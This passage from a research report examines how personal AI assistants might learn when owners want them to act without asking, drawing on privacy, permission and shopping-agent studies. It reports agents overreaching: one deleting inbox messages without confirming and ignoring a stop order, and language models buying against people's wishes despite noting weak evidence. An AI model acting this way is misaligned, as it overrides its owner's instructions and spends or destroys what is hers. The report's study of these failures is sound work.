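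The scenarios came from an existing collection of disclosures that break ordinary privacy norms. For each scenario, a language model wrote nine messages, one for each combination of three levels of detail and three levels of identifying information. In one scenario, somebody tells a mutual friend about the new routine of a survivor of domestic violence. The mildest message is "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing gives her name, says that she jogs at the park every morning, and names the organisation whose meeting she attended.

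Participants said yes or no to each message. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to judge as the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about. They also told some that a human was sending the message and others that the sender's AI assistant would send it automatically.

The study collected 1,650 boundaries from 169 American adults across 60 scenarios. In 72.1 per cent of the boundaries, the participant accepted some of the nine messages and rejected others. The participant rejected every message in 12.8 per cent and accepted every message in 15.0 per cent. A single yes-or-no permission to share would therefore have been wrong for nearly three-quarters of the boundaries.

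Delegation to an AI assistant made people more sensitive to identifying information but no more sensitive to the amount of detail. It did not make them less willing to share in general. When sharing information about themselves, people were about 24 percentage points less likely to accept a message that named them if the assistant sent it. This held for messages with little or moderate detail, but the difference for very detailed messages was not reliable.

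Recipients also objected more to messages that fully identified someone if an AI sent them. Their acceptance fell by 28 to 30 points when the sender was sharing personal information and by 13 to 15 points when the information was about someone else. But if the message didn't identify the other person, they accepted more detail about that person from an AI, by 14 to 16 points. These figures for particular messages come from an exploratory analysis, so they need confirmation.

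For senders, the comparison nearly separates preference from latitude, because one group said whether they would be comfortable sending a message themselves and the other whether they would be comfortable with an assistant sending it automatically. The 24-point gap suggests that many people would send a message naming themselves but would not let an agent do so on its own. An assistant that copied its owner's usual messages could therefore overreach. The materials were slightly artificial here, because a service such as Messenger already shows who the sender is.

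Verdicts on a few cases did not predict the others well. Two boundaries from the same person in different scenarios agreed on an average of 64 per cent of the nine messages. Two people who judged the same scenario in the same role and condition agreed on 59 per cent. Accepting messages by coin toss would have produced 50 per cent agreement.

A questionnaire about people's general need for privacy was also of limited help. When the information was about someone else, participants with a fairly low need for privacy accepted an estimated 25.4 per cent of fully identifying messages, and those with a fairly high need accepted an estimated 15.1 per cent. But both groups accepted just over 70 per cent of the messages that identified nobody.

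Asking people to judge specific cases can reveal preferences they can't put into words, because they don't have to explain their verdicts. However, the designer chooses which features vary between cases, and may leave out the one that matters. If the owner objects to a message because the colleague receiving it gossips, showing the owner nine versions that differ only in their amount of detail will not reveal the reason.

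### Reasons from contrasts

Psychologists and engineers have developed several ways to get reasons from people by asking them to compare cases instead of stating a general rule.

Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s while studying how fire commanders make decisions. The interviewer chooses a real incident in which the expert's judgement mattered and goes through it with the expert several times. They first establish what happened, then build a timeline and mark the points where the expert could have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen, and what would have changed the decision.

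The assistant could use this method on the time it annoyed its owner by accepting a client's lunch invitation. On the second pass, she might remember that she didn't mind the client or the restaurant, but that the lunch was on a Friday, when she collects her daughter from school. She had never thought to mention this. The method depends on memory, so it works best with recent incidents. It also requires a past incident, so it is unsuitable for the savings account.

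The psychologist George Kelly introduced repertory grids in 1955 to study how people understand those around them. The interviewer presents three items and asks how two of them are alike but different from the third. If the items are invitations from her old tutor, her cousin and her gym, the owner might say that the tutor and the cousin would be hurt to learn that a program had turned them down, but nobody at the gym would care. She can then rate everyone else who writes to her on a scale from "would be hurt" to "wouldn't care". Other sets of three produce other scales, and the assistant can check which ones match her decisions on actual invitations. This method avoids a weakness of the privacy study because the owner, not the designer, supplies the features.

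Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney devised ripple-down rules after years of maintaining an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. They had noticed that specialists seldom explain how they reach a conclusion and instead justify it against whatever alternative someone has proposed. In their method, the program stores each rule with the case that prompted it. When a rule gives the wrong answer, the expert sees the new case beside the stored one and names a difference between them. The program then adds an exception that applies only where that rule would have applied.

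For example, the assistant might have learned to decline Saturday invitations after she turned down a gym's open day. It then proposes to decline her manager's wedding. She compares the two invitations and says that this one is from her manager, so the assistant adds an exception to ask when the sender is her manager. A month later, it asks about a Saturday fun run that her manager has advertised to 300 people. She says it did not need to ask, and that the difference is the size of the mailing list. The assistant now has an exception to the exception, and she has not had to give a general rule about Saturdays.

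This procedure includes a useful check that the difference she names is true of the new case and false of the stored one, so she can't give a reason that applies equally to both. She may still give the wrong reason, because the wedding and the open day differ in dozens of ways. If she names some other difference when she cares that the event is a wedding, the assistant will decline her neighbour's wedding.

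These methods come mostly from work with experts, whose conclusions are often testable. For example, a blood test may show whether a specialist was right about a thyroid gland. No test can show whether the owner was right to want a say about the fun run, so in her case the methods can only produce a more complete account of her verdicts.

### Written rules

Rules capture less of the owner's tacit knowledge than cases do, because she has to state them in advance and in general terms. But she can read and correct them, and a program can enforce them.

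A user can write an instruction that nothing enforces. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when she told it to. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, six let users write permissions in ordinary language, and twelve enforce permissions predictably, either with conventional program code or by asking the user. None fully combines low user effort, formally precise rules and predictable enforcement.

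Yan tested whether rules that people set themselves would protect them better than other arrangements. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

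One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, a language model had already reviewed the actions. It approved eight and referred the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the tasks, to the participants. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

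| | Approved every action | Model reviewed actions | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions beyond the tasks that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about those actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests for a decision, per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules, per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer than people asked to approve each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points fewer than the group with a model reviewer, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-setters late and without random assignment. Among participants recruited before then,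 the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of those participants had set rules.

Most of the unrequested actions that went ahead did so because participants approved them when asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The seven unrequested actions came up 245 times in this group. The "never" rules blocked 31 of them and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133, so 148 went ahead in total.

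It isn't clear why this group approved so much, and Yan did not test any explanation. People who had chosen "never" for a category no longer saw requests in it, so the remaining requests went to more permissive participants. That raises the approval rate, but it can't explain why more of the unrequested actions went ahead overall. Perhaps people assumed that their rules had already dealt with anything dangerous.

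Yan counts any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, even if the person approves it. In this report, an assistant overreaches only if it acts without asking, so buying a lounge pass that the person approved doesn't count. Only the 15 automatic actions could count as overreach, and only if the participants hadn't meant "allow" to cover them. By this definition, the experiment is mainly evidence about how people respond to requests. It is weaker evidence that their rules didn't match how far they wanted the assistant to act without asking.

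An "ask" rule can mean two things. The aunt who wants to approve every birthday present means it literally, so her latitude is level 2 throughout the category. Someone else may choose "ask" because the agent should take some actions in the category without asking and never take others, and no single answer fits both.

Yan's data suggest that an "ask" rule commonly means either that a person wants to be asked about everything in a category or that they want to be asked about only some of it. Before the simulated day, every participant judged two examples from each category, such as paying a small fee needed for a task and buying an extra that nobody had requested. Of the 114 "ask" rules, 51 came from people who answered "ask" to both examples and 53 from people who gave two different answers. An assistant could tell which meaning applies by asking a follow-up question, such as whether the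 person would be content never to hear about some things in the category.

More specific categories would help the second group, but they wouldn't remove the need for "ask". None of the tasks required the actions involving private information, so "never" would have blocked those actions without interfering with the tasks. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't know what would come up, and a firm rule can block actions that a task needs, as the "never" rules did with 11 actions. The simulation involved no real money or messages, and people might set firmer rules if a mistake could empty their own account.

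A firm rule also has to apply to the right actions. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort 120 software tools into categories by name and description. When Yan simulated "never" rules using these categories, the rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have stopped, and stopped 4 per cent of those they should have allowed. The participants' results don't include these errors, because Yan had assigned the category of every action by hand.

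### Choosing the next question

With any of these methods, the assistant can ask only a few questions, so it needs a way to decide which ones are worth the user's time. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to her spending limit being £20, £50, £100 and £200. It can ask whether it may spend £40 without checking with her, or whether it may spend £150.

One approach is to choose the question that is expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy,

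*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the possible limits and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and the assistant's uncertainty about the limit is 1.85 bits. The information gain of a question is the amount by which its answer reduces *H* on average.

If the assistant asks about £40, she says no with probability 0.4, which leaves only £20 and no uncertainty. She says yes with probability 0.6, which leaves £50, £100 and £200 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and an entropy of 1.46 bits. The gain is 1.85 − 0.6 × 1.46, or 0.97 bits.

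If the agent asks about £150, there is a 0.1 chance that she says yes, which would reveal a limit of £200. If she says no, the three lower limits remain possible, with an entropy of 1.53 bits. The expected information gain is 1.85 − 0.9 × 1.53, or 0.47 bits.

The question about £40 is therefore twice as informative. This would still be true if she sometimes misjudged her own limit. If one answer in ten were wrong, the gains would fall to 0.51 and 0.21 bits.

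But information gain counts all uncertainty equally, regardless of what depends on it. Suppose the owner is about to spend a week in the mountains without a phone signal. While she is away, the assistant will be able to buy £40 of household goods and a £150 concert ticket that will soon sell out. If it buys the goods when she would have wanted to be asked, she pays £6 in return postage. If it doesn't buy them when she would have been happy for it to, the inconvenience is equivalent to losing £5. An unwanted ticket costs her £150. If the assistant doesn't buy the ticket when she would have been happy for it to, she misses the concert, a loss she would put at £100.

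If the assistant asks nothing, it should choose the smaller expected loss in each case:

| | Expected loss if it buys | Expected loss if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Household goods, £40 | 0.4 × £6 = £2.40 | 0.6 × £5 = £3.00 |
| Concert ticket, £150 | 0.9 × £150 = £135 | 0.1 × £100 = £10 |

The assistant should buy the goods and leave the ticket, for a total expected loss of £12.40. Asking about £40 before she leaves would remove £2.40 of that loss but would not change what the assistant does about the ticket, because even if she said yes, there would be only a one-in-six chance that her limit is £200. Asking about £150 would not change the decision about the goods, but it would remove the other £10, so it is worth about four times as much even though it is the less informative question.

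An answer is valuable only if it could change what the assistant does, and its value depends on the size of the mistake it would prevent. Here, that mistake is holding back when the user would have been content for the assistant to act. Even if an unwanted ticket cost £1,500, the question would still be worth only £10, because the assistant already plans not to buy the ticket.

If she stays within reach, the order reverses, because the assistant can check with her before each purchase and the worst outcome is a needless interruption. If each needless interruption costs her 50p, always checking wastes an average of 30p per £40 order and 5p per £150 ticket. Settling the £40 question in advance would save her £6 over twenty orders.

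Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to write the most informative question, but they did not have it calculate the information gain or tell it how harmful each mistake would be. An assistant with the same instruction could spend the whole ten minutes asking about groceries and never mention the ticket. It would need some idea of what it will face later and how much each mistake would harm her, and she may have to tell it some of that too.

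The calculation also depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the chance of a £200 limit were 2 per cent instead of 10, asking about £150 would be worth £2, less than asking about £40. Before the first conversation, the assistant can base these probabilities only on what other people allow, which varies a great deal.

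## Learning latitude from a person's decisions

Once the owner has judged a few dozen cases, her assistant can look for a rule that reproduces her judgments and apply it to cases she hasn't seen. This can work even if she couldn't have stated the rule herself.

### Policy capturing

Psychologists call this method policy capturing. A person judges many cases that differ in a few known features, and a researcher fits a simple equation that predicts the judgements from the features. The weights in the equation show how much each feature influenced the person's judgements.

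Suppose the owner looks at 40 imaginary purchases and says whether the assistant could make each one without asking. They differ in price, in whether the shop accepts returns and in whether she has used the shop before. A logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no answers, might give

log-odds of "yes" = 1 − 0.02 × price in pounds + 1.5 if she can return the item + 1 if she knows the shop.

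When the log-odds are zero, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. For an item from an unfamiliar shop, this happens at £50 if she can't return it and at £125 if she can, so being able to return it raises her limit by £75. For a £90 jacket from the same shop, the equation gives a 67 per cent chance of "yes" if she can return it and 31 per cent if she can't. She might recognise this pattern, but she probably couldn't have given the figures herself.

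The psychologist Lewis Goldberg (1970) compared equations of this kind with the people they imitated. Twenty-nine clinicians had read the personality-test profiles of 861 patients and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements, without using the patients' diagnoses, then checked both the equations and the clinicians against those diagnoses. The equations were slightly more accurate on average, with a correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.28 for the clinicians. The usual explanation is that people apply their rules inconsistently because they get tired or distracted, while an equation gives the same answer every time.

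The owner's own view is the standard for how much latitude she wants to give, so there is no separate diagnosis to check it against. If she refuses a £60 order on a bad morning and allows a nearly identical one the next day, the fitted rule may still be closer to her settled view than either answer. But the rule can also miss exceptions she made for good reasons. If she refused the order because the shop's website looked fraudulent, and the equation has no term for that, her caution would look like random variation. Asking her about the same order again would help to show whether she refused it because of the bad morning or for a reason the equation leaves out.

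Researchers can also use policy capturing to test how well people know their own rules, by asking them to recognise their fitted weights. In many studies, the weights people say they gave each feature match the fitted weights poorly. Reilly and Doherty (1989) suspected that this was partly because people had to put the weights into numbers. They showed each student several sets of fitted weights, one from the student's own judgements and the others from other people's, and asked the student to pick out their own. The students recognised their own weights better than their stated weights would have suggested.

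An assistant could use the same test by showing its owner three short rules, one fitted to her verdicts and two fitted to other people's, and asking which is hers. If she picks the right one, that is stronger evidence that the rule describes her limits than if she agrees with a rule shown alone, because the choice-blindness experiments suggest that she might accept a false account of them.

### Where shoppers draw the line

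*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) applies a form of policy capturing to shopping agents. It uses one function for how well a product fits a person and another for how far an agent may go in buying it. The second function is close to delegated latitude.

They based the clothing cases on real shoppers' reviews. For example, a shopper has complained about the fit of at least two earlier purchases and now asks for a hoodie in size M. In the base case everything is favourable, and the researchers then make one thing worse or different at a time:

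- fit: the product is a poor match for the shopper's taste
- warrant: the product information doesn't settle the shopper's known worry, either because reviews disagree or because nothing mentions it
- reversibility: the sale is final
- relative price: the price ranges from 12 to 90 per cent of the shopper's stated ceiling
- urgency: stock is low.

The product and the request stay the same, so a different answer can be traced to the factor that changed. The broad surveys of delegation could not isolate a factor in this way. A few other cases combine two problems, such as a steep, unexplained discount from a seller with no ratings.

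Fifteen annotators gave 1,110 labels to 270 cases about clothes and hotel bookings, choosing "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". A good match wasn't always enough for permission to buy automatically. In the base cases, annotators withheld it in 37 of 63 labels, mostly by choosing "confirm first". Some annotators didn't require a good match, since 29 per cent of the labels for poorly matched products were "buy automatically".

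Shimizu and colleagues then gave the cases to 16 language models from four vendors and told them that the user had delegated the purchase, wanted it completed and didn't want to hear from the agent unless truly necessary. When an annotator had not allowed an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway between 39 and 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In 60 per cent of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had itself recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting.

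These instructions pushed the models towards buying. When told to ask about any doubt, the models overreached much less but also held back in many cases where people would have let them buy. The percentages therefore describe how these models behave when told to finish the job. Newer models may do better.

To predict which automatic purchases each annotator would allow, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to some of that person's labels and tested it on the rest. With 30 to 40 labels, the median accuracy was 0.79, with a range from 0.61 to 0.93. This was better than always guessing each person's more common answer, but that method would already have had an average accuracy of 0.68. On the harder task of predicting which of three answers a person gave, models fitted to that person's own labels scored between 0.55 and 0.93, compared with 0.30 to 0.68 for models fitted to the other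 annotators' labels.

Shimizu and colleagues found that choosing a suitably cautious model and prompt for each user worked less well than learning from that user's decisions. They tested 80 combinations of five instructions and 16 models. The best single combination was right 72 per cent of the time, and choosing a separate combination for each annotator did no better. A rule learned from the annotator's labels was right 82 per cent of the time. A prompt can make an agent bolder or more cautious overall, but it can't easily make the agent stricter about final sales and more relaxed about price for a particular person.

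The researchers also converted each learned rule into a short card of instructions, with lines such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and added it to the models' prompts. The rate of unauthorised purchases fell by an average of 35 percentage points across the models, and from 74 to 20 per cent for GPT-5-mini. But the models also missed 36 per cent of the purchases that people would have allowed, up from 15 per cent. The researchers tested the cards on the same cases they had fitted them to, so the results show that models can follow such a card, not that the card would be right about new purchases. A card still has an advantage over a set of numerical weights, because the owner can read it and cross out a line.

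A rule learned from decisions about clothes didn't carry over to hotels, or the reverse. Rules applied to the other domain scored 0.31 to 0.32, about the same as random guessing among three answers, compared with 0.83 to 0.91 within a domain. This result comes from a single annotator, who was also one of the authors, because nobody else labelled all 270 cases. Part of the failure may also reflect a difference in how often automatic purchases were allowed, since the annotators as a group allowed them in 50 per cent of hotel labels but only 25 per cent of clothing labels. If the result holds for most people, an assistant that handles mail, diary, shopping and banking might need a person to judge 30 to 40 cases in each, or up to 160 altogether.

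### What role-play can show

Each card described a shopper with a history, a taste and a spending limit, and the annotators decided what they would let their agent do as if that profile were their own. This makes comparisons between annotators cleaner, because two who disagreed about a hoodie had the same stated budget and the same trouble with fit.

As in the surveys of imagined tasks, though, mistakes and interruptions had no consequences for the annotators. Someone who would worry about spending £80 of their own money may readily let an agent spend a fictional shopper's £80. The 15 annotators applied their own standards to the circumstances they were given, and the shoppers whose reviews inspired the cases might have answered differently.

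The annotators agreed only weakly, with a score of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shimizu and colleagues argue that the disagreement isn't just noise, because each person's labels help to predict that person's other labels. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show what the consistent differences are. For example, one annotator might read a stated spending limit as permission to spend up to it, while another reads it as a warning. Both would then be predictable, but their labels wouldn't show how either would instruct a real agent. Nobody labelled the same case twice, so it is also unclear how stable the answers were.

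The sample was also narrow. The researchers recruited from their own professional and academic network, and two of them supplied 30 per cent of the labels themselves, although excluding those labels barely changed the overall level of agreement.

Finally, the learning task was easier than the one a household assistant would face, because the researchers gave the regression cases already coded by the factors they had varied. A real assistant would first have to notice that no review mentions sleeve length and that its owner cares about sleeves.

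### Borrowing from similar users

An owner is unlikely to make 160 decisions before her assistant becomes useful. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the number needed in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* by also using the decisions of similar people.

They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant, and later excluded two of them for invalid answers. Each participant answered 20 questions about what data the assistant could share with software tools to complete a task, such as retrieving last year's tax filing. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need. Participants could answer "yes, always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "no, never share". The table gives the average percentage of each answer for data that the tasks needed, with the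 two middle answers combined.

| Domain | Always share | Ask me next time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6 | 41.5 | 2.9 |
| Health and fitness | 48.9 | 43.4 | 7.7 |
| Smart home | 41.6 | 49.1 | 9.3 |
| Travel | 36.0 | 53.5 | 10.5 |
| Shopping | 32.2 | 55.8 | 12.0 |
| Work and productivity | 30.8 | 60.6 | 8.6 |
| Social | 30.4 | 61.5 | 8.1 |
| Finance | 22.2 | 60.9 | 16.9 |
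| All | 33.8 | 55.5 | 10.7 |

The averages don't show the large differences within some domains. For travel, participants chose "always share" 43.9 per cent of the time for the calendar but only 17.8 per cent for cloud storage, where the assistant would have found passport scans and visa records.

Wu and colleagues then built a system to predict the answers in two ways. One is in-context learning, in which a language model reads a person's earlier decisions in its prompt and predicts the next one without retraining. The prompt also included the person's age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. The model returned "share" or "don't share" with a confidence score.

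The other way is collaborative filtering, which shops and streaming services use to recommend products. It starts from a grid with a row for each person and a column for each request. Each filled cell records whether the person agreed to share, but most cells are empty. The method learns a list of numbers for each person and each request, chosen so that multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a high score where the person agreed. It then uses these numbers to predict the empty cells. Unlike a language model, it can't handle a kind of data that nobody in the grid has been asked to share.

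The combined system adds the most confident predictions from collaborative filtering to the language model's prompt. The researchers tested all three versions on questions held out from each person's record. The table shows accuracy on all decisions, accuracy on those where the system was confident, and the share where it was confident, all in per cent.

| Method | Accuracy, all decisions | Accuracy, confident predictions | Share covered |
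|---|---|---|---|
| Own history (in-context learning) | 84.4 | 89.9 | 18.8 |
| Similar users (collaborative filtering) | 83.3 | 95.8 | 27.3 |
| Both | 85.1 | 94.4 | 25.9 |

The 94.4 per cent accuracy in the paper's abstract therefore applies to about a quarter of the decisions. To reach 85.1 per cent overall, the combined system must have been right on about 82 per cent of the rest. Adding data from similar users to the person's own history raised accuracy by less than one percentage point across all decisions. It helped more with the confident predictions, where data from similar users alone did slightly better than the combination.

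Without any personal history, the system was 66.9 per cent accurate. In the test data, 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions allowed sharing, so always sharing would have been right 69.3 per cent of the time. That comparison is slightly unfair to the system, because always sharing would have disclosed everything people wanted to withhold, while the system without history wrongly disclosed 30.6 per cent of it. With full history, the system wrongly disclosed 15.2 per cent.

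Past decisions from one to four questions raised accuracy considerably, to 77.7 per cent. But a question usually involved more than one piece of data, so four questions could supply well over four decisions.

The test's largest limitation is that Wu and colleagues kept only the "always" and "never" answers, leaving out people's most common response, which was to ask next time. The system had to separate data the assistant could share freely from data it must never share, but it never had to recognise when a person wanted to be asked. The 85.1 per cent result therefore doesn't measure how well it would decide between asking and acting.

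### How much weight to give other people

The simplest way to combine one person's record with other people's is to treat the population average as if it came from earlier decisions by the same person. Let *m* be the population's approval rate, *w* the number of decisions it counts as, and *k* the number of approvals in the person's own *n* decisions. The estimate is

(*w* × *m* + *k*) / (*w* + *n*).

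Suppose that people approve 22 per cent of an assistant's requests about money on average, and that this average is given the weight of ten decisions when estimating an owner's approval rate. If the owner has approved three of four requests, the estimate is (2.2 + 3) / 14, or 37 per cent. If she has approved 30 of 40, it is (2.2 + 30) / 50, or 64 per cent. Her own rate is 75 per cent in both cases, but the second estimate is closer to it because 40 decisions are much less likely than four to produce that rate by chance.

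The weight shouldn't be a guess, because it depends on how much people differ. If individual approval rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, then

*w* = *m*(1 − *m*) / *v* − 1,

where *v* is the variance of people's rates. A weight of ten corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12.5 percentage points between people. If it were 30 points, the weight would fall to about 0.9, and three approvals out of four would already give an estimate of 65 per cent. When people are very different from one another, the assistant should therefore abandon the average quickly and rely on the owner's own decisions.

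How much people differ depends on the kind of decision. In the data from Wu and colleagues, answers about music listening history had a standard deviation of 0.125, which means that about 98 per cent of them were the same. For account credentials it was 0.498, a split of roughly 55 to 45. Other people's answers would therefore almost always predict a person's answer about listening history, but would do little better than chance for credentials.

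Shimizu and colleagues found a similar contrast. Two annotators agreed 71 per cent of the time about final sales, but only 39 per cent of the time about price differences and 34 per cent about poorly matched products. A shopping assistant could reasonably start with other people's caution about final sales and learn its owner's attitude to price from her own decisions. The rule that scored 82 per cent in their study worked partly in this way, starting from the other annotators' labels and moving towards the individual's as evidence accumulated.

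Pooling across domains works the same way. The assistant treats the owner's record with travel as a few extra decisions about money, and counts more of them the more closely the two domains usually agree. Wu and colleagues found that 73.4 per cent of their participants had fairly similar approval rates across domains (a standard deviation below 0.2). This is compatible with the failure to transfer from clothes to hotels, because a person may agree to about half of all requests in every domain and still weigh price heavily in one and hardly at all in another.

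### When other people mislead

An average approval rate may not describe any individual. A rate of 22 per cent could mean that everyone approves about a fifth of requests, or that 22 per cent of people approve everything and the rest approve nothing. In the second case, one approval would show that the owner belongs to the permissive group, but an assistant that gave the average a weight of ten would raise its estimate to only 29 per cent and keep asking her long after it should have stopped. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues found signs of such a division over money.

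People with uneven preferences are harder still to predict. One of Wu's participants readily shared data for smart-home devices, travel and health but usually refused for social life, finance and shopping. The system predicted this person's decisions correctly only 49 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues suspect that it generalised from each group of domains to the other, and so expected too much sharing in the second group and too little in the first. An owner who lets her assistant manage her diary but not her savings has similarly uneven preferences.

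The language model also relied too heavily on other people's decisions. When a recommendation from similar users was wrong, the model still tended to follow it, even though the same prompt included the person's own history. These recommendations were correct 89.5 per cent of the time for the fifth of participants whose decisions the model predicted least accurately, compared with 99.5 per cent for the fifth whose decisions it predicted most accurately.

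Other people's decisions can reflect common mistakes as well as common preferences. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78 per cent of the time. An assistant that learned from these answers would overshare for someone who did not make that mistake.

When an assistant relies on other people's decisions, becoming too bold can do more harm than becoming too cautious. It therefore seems safer to let other people's refusals restrict the assistant from the start, but to let their approvals extend what it may do only after the owner has made some decisions of their own.

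### Permissions that depend on one another

An assistant can also learn more from each decision if it knows which permissions depend on others. For example, it can't place an order without using a payment card, so if the owner refuses to let it use her card, it doesn't need to ask whether it may place the order.

*Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) builds this kind of dependence into a neural network called PATH. For each permission, the network estimates the probability that a user would grant it if she had already granted the permissions it requires, then multiplies this by the probabilities of those earlier permissions. Suppose it estimates a probability of 0.9 that a user would let the assistant read her mail, 0.8 that she would then let it draft replies, and 0.5 that she would then let it send them. The final probabilities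 are 0.9, 0.72 and 0.36, so the network can never predict that she would allow sending but forbid reading.

The multiplication would make PATH ask too often when one action requires two permissions that people tend to grant together. Suppose 60 per cent of similar users would let the assistant use both their shopping account and their card, and the rest would allow neither. The chance that a user allows both is then 0.6, but PATH multiplies 0.6 by 0.6, so its estimated probability of placing an order can't exceed 0.36.

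Most of the evidence for PATH comes from simulated users. In the first two tests, the researchers generated decisions from an equation, and in the third they had ChatGPT invent 500 users and answer for them. The fourth used real answers from 201 participants in the survey by Wu and colleagues. The researchers trained the network on 150 of these participants and another 500 users invented by ChatGPT, then tested it on the remaining 51 participants.

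The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen granted permission above a randomly chosen one that wasn't granted. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. PATH scored 0.90 and 0.88 on the first two simulations, 0.77 on the invented users and 0.68 on the real ones. On the real data, an older method that also respects the hierarchy matched PATH's AUC, but PATH did better on another measure that rewards correctly identifying the permissions people granted.

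The drop to 0.68 is a reason for caution about simulated users, but it also reflects a harder task. Cui and colleagues counted only "always share" as permission and grouped both "ask me next time" answers with "never". Their network therefore had to distinguish when to act from when to ask, which the test by Wu and colleagues had avoided. It also had to predict each person's answers from background information, such as attitudes to AI and privacy, without seeing any of that person's decisions. The score suggests that such information is a weak basis for deciding when a new owner would want her assistant to act without asking.

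### Knowing which cases are uncertain

The methods so far mostly produce a best guess about a person's limits, but an assistant also needs to know how much evidence supports that guess. It should avoid assuming too much about what form those limits take. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) is pessimistic about building any formal theory of risk into an agent, and suggests that agents could instead learn each user's attitudes from behaviour or feedback.

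*Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) proposes learning a person's tolerance for risk with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function without fixing its form in advance. The method assumes that the person's tolerance is similar for similar actions, so if they approve a £40 grocery order, its estimate rises sharply for a £45 order and barely at all for a £400 flight. For every possible action, it keeps an estimate, *μ*, and a standard deviation, *σ*, which is small for actions similar to those the person has already decided on and large for very different ones.

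The person's answers are only "approve" or "deny", so the method needs a link between tolerance and approval. Ou uses a probit model, in which the probability of approval rises along an S-shaped curve as tolerance increases. In its standard form, after allowing for uncertainty about the tolerance, that probability is

Φ(*μ* / √(1 + *σ*²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *μ* is 1 and *σ* is 0.2, the probability is 84 per cent. If *μ* is still 1 but *σ* is 3, because the owner has never decided anything similar, it is only 62 per cent. The same best guess gives a less certain prediction when there is less evidence behind it.

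The system asks the person when this probability is close to one half, because the outcome is then most uncertain. Otherwise, it allows or blocks the action. The approach borrows from a method that finds a person's favourite design by asking them to compare designs, but it aims to divide all possible actions into those to allow, block and ask about. Each question also gives the system information where it has the least, so it should need fewer questions than if it chose them at random.

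A prediction near one half can arise because the owner has never faced a similar case, or because she has faced many and decided them almost evenly, as with the neighbour's invitations. In the first case, her answer will teach the assistant a good deal. In the second, another answer will teach it little, and it may have to keep asking for as long as such cases arise. The assistant could tell the two cases apart by comparing *σ*.

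The system also treats its confidence that the owner will approve as permission to act, so it would soon start sending birthday presents to her nieces and nephews without asking.

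## What an approval does and does not reveal

Methods that learn from a person's decisions usually treat an approval as a record of what she wanted. If she taps "yes" when her assistant asks to pay a £45 invoice, the model gains one example of a payment she wanted. But people also tap "yes" for reasons that have little to do with the payment.

### From "she approved it" to "she wanted it"

The inference needs four premises:

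1. She noticed the request.
2. She understood what she was agreeing to.
3. She could easily have refused.
4. She chose by her own standard.

The first premise fails if she approves the invoice along with eleven other requests while running for a train. In a survey of software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent approved by default. These figures are self-reported, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

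The second fails if the £45 is the first instalment of a two-year contract and the request shows only the payee and the sum. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working with people's files and finds that requests showing a command but not its effects played a part in 31. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the file contains. People can also read a request properly and still misjudge what the task needs, as the participants who overshared in the survey by Wu, Yang and colleagues did.

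The third fails if the agent asks at ten to midnight whether it may renew home insurance that expires at midnight. The price has gone up by £80, and the owner would have liked to compare other offers, but refusing would leave her uninsured. Her approval shows that she prefers expensive insurance to none. Refusing can also be a nuisance because the agent stops work until she explains what it should do instead.

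The fourth fails if the request ends with "I recommend approving this" and she agrees because she assumes the assistant knows best. The assistant would then count its own recommendation as evidence of her preference. Yan avoided this problem in the experiment on user-written rules by describing each action without recommending approval.

### Many explanations for the same record

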